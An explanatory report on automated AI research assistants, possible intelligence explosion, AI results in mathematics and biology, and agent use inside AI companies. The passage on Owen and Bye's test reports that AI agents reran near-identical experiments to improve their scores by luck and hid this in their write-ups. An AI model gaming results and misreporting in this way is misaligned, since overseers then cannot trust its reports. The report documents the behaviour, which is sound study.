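# Automated AI research assistants and the pace of capability gains between model releases

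## What is an automated research assistant?

An automated research assistant is an AI system that does part of a researcher's work. It may write and run the code for an experiment, read the results, check a proof or draft the write-up. Scientists in many fields use such systems, and the companies that build them use them to develop the next version. This could create a feedback loop, because if the assistants speed up AI research, better assistants arrive sooner and may then help more. Researchers disagree about how strong this feedback is and whether it could compress years of progress into months.

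### Models, agents and releases

The core of an automated research assistant is a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers and the program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question or a file of code, into an output. Training sets the numbers, broadly in two stages. During pre-training, the model processes enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the numbers so that the model predicts the data better. During post-training, developers make the model useful by giving it examples of good answers, or by letting it attempt tasks and then adjusting the numbers so that the kind of attempt that succeeded becomes more likely. This trial-and-error method, called reinforcement learning, suits mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers quickly.

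Real training is messier than this simple picture, as *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out. That paper is from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. The simple picture is enough for most purposes, as long as it is clear that a developer can improve an existing model with further post-training, without repeating the pre-training. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as a possible way to avoid training runs that can take three months or more.

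A model on its own only returns an output. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. It receives a goal, issues a command such as "run this program", gets the result, and keeps issuing commands until it finishes or gives up. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. *When AI builds itself* describes the shift from chatbots to agents at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Until 2025, staff copied short snippets of code from a chatbot into an editor. Then agents began to write and edit whole files. By mid-2026, agents ran the code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents.

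Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model an open-source codebase and a real bug report. The model must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Once models score close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer separate a good model from a better one. Scores also depend on the harness, so a higher score doesn't always mean the model itself has improved.

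A model is released when a company lets customers use it, but by then it has usually been in use inside the company for some time. Anthropic's chart of how much code its engineers produce marks internal access to its model Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company restricted its GPT-6 Astra model to higher-security research environments because of possible hacking abilities. Customers did not get Astra until September. Chan and colleagues conclude that a company could automate much of its research before anyone outside noticed.

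### From assistant to full automation

"Assistant", "intern" and "researcher" are loose terms for AI systems, and companies have an interest in using the grander ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from AI that only generates hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. The further along this range a system is, the less a person has to specify. Anthropic compares this to a human career. A new employee gets a fully specified task ("The export button isn't working, please fix it"). A more experienced one gets a goal and works out the method. The most senior people decide which problems to work on.

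An assistant, in this sense, does pieces on request. A person chooses the task, usually chooses the method too, and joins the pieces together.

OpenAI uses "research intern" for a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It differs from an assistant mostly in the length and continuity of its work. Over a task of that size, the system has to plan, notice its own errors and recover from them, while a person still chooses the question and describes what a good answer would look like. OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached this level. The word "intern" can wrongly suggest a new colleague. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the system as "a parallel execution layer around human researchers". Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own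 office and reported in *Our latest work* that none met its standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its own capability index.

An automated researcher carries out a whole project, from the idea to the tested result, under human supervision. OpenAI hopes to have one by March 2028. Besides working for longer, the system has to come up with the idea, abandon it if it fails, and report honestly on whether it worked. Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave two strong models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each (GPUs are the chips used for most AI training) and told them to invent a post-training technique that would beat a good existing one. For comparison, they used a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

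Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training down a lot. When Owen and Bye corrected for the slowdown and excluded the gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%. Both agents had rerun nearly identical experiments so that luck would improve their scores, and neither was candid about this in its write-up. This is only one task, and the comparison is demanding because the paper describes an idea that worked, while most human attempts at a new technique presumably fail. Still, the models could not do the whole project, even though they can write training code and launch experiments perfectly well.

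The line between intern and researcher is blurry in practice because ideas do not always have a single source. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, some described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification.

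A fully automated research assistant can find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. If the solution is a better AI system, this is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic defines as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor. Anthropic says it has not reached this point.

Epoch AI's finer scale rates single tasks, rather than whole systems, from 0 to 5. A 0 means that AI adds nothing, 1 that it is occasionally convenient, 2 that it assists, 3 that it collaborates, 4 that it leads, and 5 that it works autonomously. A researcher's daily work changes most between 3 and 4. At 3, a person directs the AI closely and combines the results, while at 4 the person makes a high-level request, occasionally corrects the course and approves the output. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains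 that Anthropic uses this scale to report on its own research. The ratings match the rungs only approximately.

| Rung | What the system does | What people still supply | Nearest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Pieces of work on request | The task, usually the method, and the assembly | 2 |
| Research intern | Well-defined tasks of up to a few days | The question, the test of success, corrections | 3 to 4 |
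| Automated researcher | Whole projects | Priorities, supervision, approval | 4 on most tasks |
| Full automation | Everything, including the choice of problems | Nothing that the work requires | 5 on all tasks |

One system can sit on several rungs at once, depending on the task, and so it helps to know what the tasks are.

### One project through six phases

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks using O\*NET, a catalogue of about 1,000 American occupations, but its entry for computer researchers is too general to be much use here. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks and sorted them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

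Suppose a researcher has a hunch that a model can reach the same quality with less computation if it trains on easy examples before hard ones.

The team must first decide whether the hunch deserves any resources, because computing is scarce and other ideas compete for it. In this example, the project gets two weeks and 10,000 GPU-hours. AI has made some progress on this kind of judgement. In their paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts.

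Next, the researcher designs the experiment. The researcher will train several small models in the ordinary way and several with the reordered data, stop each one when it reaches the same score on the same test, and compare how much computing each needed. The researcher should choose the number of runs before anyone has seen a result.

To build the experiment, someone writes the code that sorts the examples by difficulty, prepares the dataset and checks that nothing else differs between the two groups. To run it, someone launches the training, watches for problems and restarts whatever crashes. In a large company, this phase also includes keeping the chip clusters working and finished models available to users.

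Now suppose the ordinary runs needed 1,000 GPU-hours on average and the reordered ones 800. The researcher has to analyse whether the 20% saving is real. Runs of the same recipe vary, so if the ordinary runs ranged from 750 to 1,250 GPU-hours, the difference may be luck. The agents in Owen and Bye's test knowingly made mistakes at this step. The saving may also vanish in bigger models, since small experiments can be a poor guide to what works at full scale. Finally, the researcher has to communicate the result and its uncertainties to whoever decides on a larger trial, and the cycle starts again.

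A saving that survives these steps still has to go into the training run for the company's main model, along with many other changes. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

The phases take very different amounts of time. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers interviewed in 2024 said that hypotheses came quickly and implementation was slow. This partly explains why agents that write code became useful in AI research so early. Agents' performance also varies within a phase. According to OpenAI figures reported by Infobae, the company's agents complete 79% of the jobs that involve watching a training run but only 35% of those that involve launching one.

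Anthropic gives each new Claude model a test that resembles the middle of this project. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while keeping the same training and correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic's staff chose the goal and the measure of success beforehand, so the test covers building, running and analysing, but not deciding. A gain on one small piece of code also doesn't mean that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) would become 52 times cheaper to train.

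### Level, rate and acceleration

AI progress speeds up when the rate of improvement increases, which takes more than a rise in the level of capability. Suppose an index of capability rises from 150 to 165 in a year, a rate of 15 points a year. If it reaches 180 after another year, the models are much better than they were at the start, but progress has not accelerated, because the rate is still 15. If it reaches 187 instead, the second year's gain is 22 points and progress has accelerated. If it reaches only 175, the gain is 10 points, so progress has slowed even though the models have improved.

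To tell whether progress is accelerating, we need to compare at least two rates of improvement, which requires measuring capability at three or more points in time. Comparing this year's models with last year's gives only one rate, so even a large improvement doesn't show acceleration.

Some measures, such as the time horizon, grow by multiplication. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If it goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight at equal intervals, each interval adds more hours than the last, but the doubling time stays the same. This growth curves upward on an ordinary graph and forms a straight line on a logarithmic one. It makes more sense to say that such a measure accelerates when its doubling time gets shorter. Anthropic claims that this has happened, with the doubling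 time falling from seven months to about four, which would raise the horizon's yearly growth from a factor of about 3.3 to a factor of 8.

This report uses working definitions of three patterns of progress. Progress is gradual when each release adds about as much as expected from the recent rate. Gradual progress can be very fast, and its rate may drift upwards over the years. A step is a single release that adds far more than expected, after which the rate returns to roughly its old value. Progress is compressed when gains that would have taken several years at the old rate arrive within a year or less.

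Here is how each might look, using invented numbers, if an index had been rising 15 points a year and a new model came out every four months.

| Pattern | Start | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 12 | Year's gain, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 150 | 155 | 160 | 165 | 1 |
| Step at month 8 | 150 | 155 | 170 | 175 | 1.7 |
| Compressed | 150 | 158 | 172 | 195 | 3 |

In the middle row, one release raises the index by 15 points, where the trend would have given 5. This puts the index eight months ahead of the trend, and it stays that far ahead. In the bottom row, each release raises the index by more than the one before.

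Compressed progress is close to what Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion, an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. They contrast it with the "rapid but largely steady progress" of recent years. In their definition, AI itself causes the acceleration, but a sudden abundance of chips could also produce the pattern in the bottom row. That pattern also doesn't establish whether the rate would keep rising in the second year or fall back to 15.

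Releases can also make gradual progress look sudden. If a company improves a model in five small stages, uses every stage internally and sells only the last, its customers will see one jump where its own researchers saw five small improvements.

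## What can AI systems do in mathematics and the natural sciences?

In 2026, AI systems began to solve mathematics problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. They have far fewer documented results in biology and chemistry, where it is often hard to tell how much the AI contributed to a laboratory result. A computer can check a proof, but testing a claim about a cell or a drug usually requires an experiment. This difference affects how much of science would speed up if AI research sped up.

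### Problems with known answers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems. For Tier 4, its hardest part, mathematicians wrote research-level problems whose answers they already knew, so that a program could mark each attempt. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

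The two scores come from slightly different versions of FrontierMath. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, which fixed errors in 42% of all problems and has 43 problems in Tier 4. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but they can't explain most of a rise this large.

Tier 4 is still an incomplete test of research ability, because somebody has already solved every problem in it. A researcher working on an open question does not know whether it has an answer or whether known methods can reach it.

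### Problems nobody had solved

Epoch AI's newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, uses open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). He posed many hundreds of problems, some of which became central to whole subfields while others attracted almost no attention. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website, which listed 1,217 problems by September 2026, 652 of them unsolved.

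People had been using Erdős problems as an informal test of AI for over a year. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain why this test was unsatisfactory. Many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Companies also announced their successes without saying how many problems they had tried, what the attempts cost or how much human experts had helped. The mathematician Terence Tao made these complaints in a 2026 lecture and added that a model may have seen much of a "new" solution in its training data.

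Bloom therefore chose 68 conjectures that he considered important and difficult. If a human solved any of them, the solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. One of the problems is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes a separate conjecture for each.

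The model receives each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. It must prove either the conjecture or its negation. It can write and run code, use a computer algebra system and search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but it has no internet access. It gets one attempt per problem, which ends when it succeeds, spends $300 or uses 72 hours of working time. A separate program then checks that the submission proves exactly the original statement and that every step is valid. This program runs where the model can't tamper with it.

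Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models on 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours.

Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. These don't count towards the official score, but they help distinguish luck from ability. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

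| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of these problems on every attempt. It made 172 attempts on the problems it never solved, so a few more tries were not enough for most of them. The costs in the table leave out failed attempts. With those included, the total was over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

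The same model scored 98% on Tier 4 and 3% here. Open problems are harder, but Astra also had to write its proofs in Lean, which can take much more work than finding the argument. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model could have the right idea for an Erdős problem and still run out of money while writing it up in Lean, so the 3% may well understate Astra's mathematical ability.

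The score is also weak evidence of ability in other kinds of mathematics. Bloom chose the problems according to his own taste, and seven of them concern one topic, Sidon sets.

Later results soon surpassed the benchmark's baseline. By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

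### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's most famous result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) announced an unreleased model's proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time.

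OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's public prices that the computing cost $6–10 million, or $15–20 million including the company's attempts on other famous problems. The 166-page proof came with a Lean version, which compiled. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the community seemed to agree that the result was correct.

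People can agree that the proof is correct without understanding it. Gómez-Serrano said that the paper "is not written for humans" and that mathematicians have so far learned little from it, because it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. Mathematicians wanted a solution partly for new methods that might eventually improve models of turbulence, but somebody still has to extract those methods from the proof.

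The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were close to their own solution, with help from AI tools that included OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI says it began its effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen. Buckmaster believes that the company, or its agents, knew more about his approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies having used the pair's prompts or proofs. If Buckmaster is right, the episode is weaker evidence that an AI system can solve a major problem on its own, though the proof would be just as valid.

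In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two proofs. If so, the Lean check supports only the one in the code, and mathematicians must check the one in the paper themselves.

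### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as "a broad range of new mathematical results". The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, in fields from algebra to theoretical computer science.

OpenAI, unusually, disclosed roughly how many problems the model attempted. The total was about 4,000, so the 372 families amount to roughly 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63% of the 372 and a solution of special cases for another 27%. On that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) explains that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough,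 so the true share may be higher.

These results were much cheaper than the Navier–Stokes proof. The average one took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. As with the Erdős problems, this estimate leaves out failed attempts. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per published family would be nearly eleven times higher, which most mathematics departments could still afford.

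It is unclear how many of the proofs are right. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two, which relied on it. It also revised 14 others. Some of the revisions repaired proofs and corrected claims, while one updated a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

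The small number of withdrawals is a poor estimate of the error rate, because experts have read only some of the papers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of them had a Lean proof. The writing also slows readers down. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

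By late November the checking was still far from complete. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would give outsiders a much better idea of what it can and can't do.

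On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension (mathematicians had proved it only up to three) and disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. It also claimed to have settled half of the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium problem, by showing that the theory behind much of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five outside physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November. They had confirmed that the Lean statement matched the physical problem, and Lean had checked the rest. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had still not released.

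The Yang–Mills case shows how the work now divides between people and machines. Lean can verify that the steps of a proof follow from one another, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the answer is new or important. Mistakes about novelty have already embarrassed OpenAI. In October 2025, a vice president of the company claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had found existing solutions in the literature. When OpenAI announced ten new results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

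Other developers' models can do this too, although OpenAI has published the most. In July Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about polynomials, and said that Claude Fable 5 had found it. Counterexamples like this are especially easy to trust because anyone can do the calculation that confirms them.

All this is strong evidence that AI systems can do original mathematics. But they still fail on most of the hard problems they try, and the labs publish too little about their methods to show how much human guidance the successes needed.

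### The laboratory sciences

The best controlled evidence from biology concerns beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble parts of the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) and the internet, while the other had only the internet. The trial tested whether AI makes such work easier for people without training, which bears on the risk of misuse.

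In the group with LLMs, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. That is about four people against five, too few to show that either group did better on this measure. The researchers later pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. Because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

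The trial tested only novices doing physical laboratory work with models from mid-2025, so it does not show that AI is no help in a laboratory. An experienced biologist may gain more from a model's advice, because she can tell good advice from bad and has the manual skill to follow it. No similar trial has tested models from 2026.

Claims about discoveries are harder to assess. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since a model can contribute usefully to a project that people have nearly finished. But if the Copenhagen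 group's account is right, the discovery is much weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone.

Automated laboratories, in which robots carry out the experiments, let a model test its own suggestions. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to such a laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way to make a protein using a mixture of cell parts instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed a batch of recipes, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to propose the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the protein cost 40% less to make. The task suits AI because each test quickly gives a clear number. The companies ran the study themselves, on one protein, so it's hard to say how well the approach would work elsewhere.

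Software that checks the results of automated experiments can be unreliable. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic materials science laboratory had made about 40 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Software had identified the products from their X-ray patterns, but other chemists re-examined the patterns and concluded that the laboratory had probably made no new materials.

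### Why the fields differ

A model that has a good idea once in every hundred tries is far more valuable in mathematics than in laboratory biology, because finding the good idea costs so little. If the ideas are proofs in Lean, the model can make a hundred attempts and keep the one that passes. If each idea is a change to a cell that takes three weeks and $5,000 to test, a laboratory with enough space and staff could test all hundred at once, but it would spend $500,000 and still wait three weeks. It would also have to repeat the successful test, because the result might be a false positive.

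Easy checking also helps during training, because reinforcement learning depends on checking a model's answers. In mathematics and coding, a developer can produce nearly unlimited practice material. In biology, as Chan and colleagues point out, feedback from the real world may be slower, noisier and more expensive, so a model gets less feedback to learn from and some of it is wrong.

Existing data can partly make up for this. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years. It transformed that part of biology because the data were already in one public database and a consistent format. Few other biological questions have comparable data. Scientists often don't publish failed experiments, and they may leave out details, such as how they handled the cells, that decide whether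 an experiment works.

AI should do best wherever someone can state the goal precisely and test an answer quickly, even in biology. Mathematics doesn't always meet these conditions better than the natural sciences do. For example, a physics simulation may be quick to check, while it may take years to see whether a new mathematical theory is valuable.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

So AI could improve very quickly at some things without improving as quickly at the things that matter most to other people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model of this, which distinguishes a narrow capability, useful for improving AI algorithms, from a broad capability, useful in the wider economy. In the model, better algorithms raise both, but only the narrow capability helps produce still better algorithms.

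The model asks when progress would speed up by itself, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing held fixed. Its main variable is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of capability needs half as much computing. Suppose that efficiency rises by 1%. This can change the speed of further improvement in two ways:

- Directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. Call the percentage change in speed *s*.
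- Through the narrow capability, because better AI systems find improvements faster. Call this percentage change *n*.

The percentage growth rate of efficiency rises if *s* + *n* is greater than 1, because a 1% increase in efficiency then makes improvements arrive more than 1% faster, and it falls if the sum is less than 1. This condition doesn't include broad capability, so in principle AI research could accelerate even if AI were no better at anything else.

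Whether the broad capability also accelerates depends on how much each gain in efficiency improves it. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency improves the broad capability by 0.5%. If efficiency grows by 10% a month, the broad capability grows by about 5% a month. If efficiency later grows by 15% a month, but a 1% rise now improves the broad capability by only 0.2%, the broad capability grows by about 3% a month, even though AI research has sped up.

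In the paper's terms, this adds a third number, *p*, to the condition. It is the percentage by which that pass-through changes when efficiency rises by 1%. The broad capability accelerates only if *s* + *n* + *p* is greater than 1. Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 0.4, *n* is 0.8 and *p* is −0.5. Efficiency accelerates because *s* + *n* is 1.2, but growth in the broad capability slows because the total of all three is only 0.7.

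A lack of data could lower the pass-through. Cunningham and colleagues think scaling up current methods might be enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, where computers already do well, but not at practical work for which good data are scarce. The evidence from mathematics and biology is reasonably consistent with this view, but it doesn't measure the pass-through. A model's failure to help a novice in 2025 is weak evidence of how much the next gain in efficiency would help an expert.

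The paper also says that its two categories are too sharply separated. A "narrow" acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and coding as well as AI research, because answers in all three are easy to check. It would still affect the economy greatly, though very unevenly. Skills might also transfer between fields, so that a model that becomes much better at planning software experiments also becomes better at planning biological ones. In that case, *p* could be close to zero.

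### Could AI compress decades of biology into a few years?

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei estimates that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. That period begins only once we have what he calls powerful AI, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and run as millions of copies, each working faster than a person. The performance of today's research assistants therefore isn't a direct test of his estimate.

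Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology. They are often tools, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR, that make many other experiments possible. Small groups of very capable people tend to make these discoveries, and often could have made them much earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use the system to edit genes. If a lack of good ideas is holding biology back, millions of brilliant researchers might find them ten times as fast. Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

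Thinking is only part of scientific work, which limits how much time AI can save by making the thinking faster. In a hypothetical ten-year drug programme, scientists spend two years thinking: choosing a target, designing molecules and interpreting data. The other eight go on growing cells, testing for safety in animals, manufacturing the drug, recruiting patients and waiting to see whether they get better. Even if AI made the thinking instantaneous, the programme would still take eight years, so it would run only 1.25 times as fast.

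Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, and says that it reached a candidate drug in about 18 months. The company began testing it in people around the end of 2021 and by mid-2025 had published the results of a trial with 71 patients. The trial was encouraging but far too small to show that the drug works, and the slow part of development was still ahead. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much if experiments, supply chains and regulation still take time.

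Amodei anticipates this objection and replies that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting any benefit takes many patients and a long time. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller and shorter trial. The COVID-19 vaccines went from design to authorisation in less than a year. AI could therefore shorten the other eight years by designing better drugs.

I would put less weight on the vaccines than he does.

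The trials were unusually quick because so many people were catching the virus during the pandemic that researchers soon had enough cases to compare the groups, and because governments had paid for manufacturing in advance. In a disease that progresses over years, such as Alzheimer's, a trial of even an excellent drug has to last long enough for untreated patients to get noticeably worse.

Amodei's estimate concerns the total amount of progress, which can grow even if no single programme becomes faster. For example, if better choices of target raised the number of drug programmes that succeed from 10 in 100 to 50 in 100, medicine would gain five times as many drugs from the same number of programmes. Companies could also run more programmes at once if they had the money and enough patients volunteered.

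Running programmes side by side doesn't help when one depends on another. If two drug programmes take eight years each, and scientists can design the second drug only after the first programme has shown why the first drug failed, the two will take at least sixteen years. The estimate therefore depends on how much of the next century's progress in biology requires such sequences, and how much is held up by a lack of ideas that someone could have today. The estimate is more plausible for laboratory tools, which scientists can test on cells within weeks, than for treatments of diseases that progress slowly.

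## How much of AI companies' research do AI systems do?

By the summer of 2026, AI systems wrote most of Anthropic's code and, by the company's own estimate, led about a quarter of its research. At OpenAI, agents ran for about three times as many hours as the research staff worked. People at both companies still chose the questions and decided which results to pursue. Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, and they measure different things, such as running time, lines of code and tasks.

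### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI published its figures on 6 September 2026. They cover everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and most of their use of agents.

At the start of the year, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. OpenAI reports that by mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay. At that rate, a researcher would use about $140,000 worth in a year of 230 working days. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth a day.

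OpenAI also tracks the agents' total running time, which before June was less than the research staff's total working time. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours per person per workday. That could mean three agents per person running throughout the working day, or one running around the clock.

This doesn't mean that agents do three-quarters of the research. An agent may finish in ten minutes what would take a person all morning, or spend all night on an approach that a person would have quickly dropped.

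OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its computing capacity also grew a lot over the same period. More capacity would allow more experiments even without agents, so we can't tell from the increase how much the agents contributed.

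OpenAI sorted its agents' output, measured in tokens (small chunks of text), into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research to see what researchers use agents for. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown for every kind of work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

Token counts are a poor measure of planning, because the code for an experiment may take thousands of tokens while the decision to cancel it takes one sentence. A small share of tokens could therefore correspond to a larger influence on planning. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing.

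Some of the more convincing evidence comes from OpenAI's internal support for researchers. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people where those questions went instead. The simplest explanation is that researchers now ask an agent, though better documentation might explain part of the decline.

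OpenAI also tried to measure how often agents succeed. An AI classifier examined agent sessions from January to July, judged their outcomes and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, but agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on harder tasks. They could often complete tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but more than half of those successes involved at least one human intervention.

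The success rates leave out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which probably favours tasks with a definite end, such as fixing a crash, over vaguer ones, such as working out why a training method performs poorly. The rates also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. If researchers learn which jobs agents do well and hand over only those, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. It will understate improvement if researchers respond to better agents by handing over harder jobs. Sorting tasks by length corrects for this only partly, since two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

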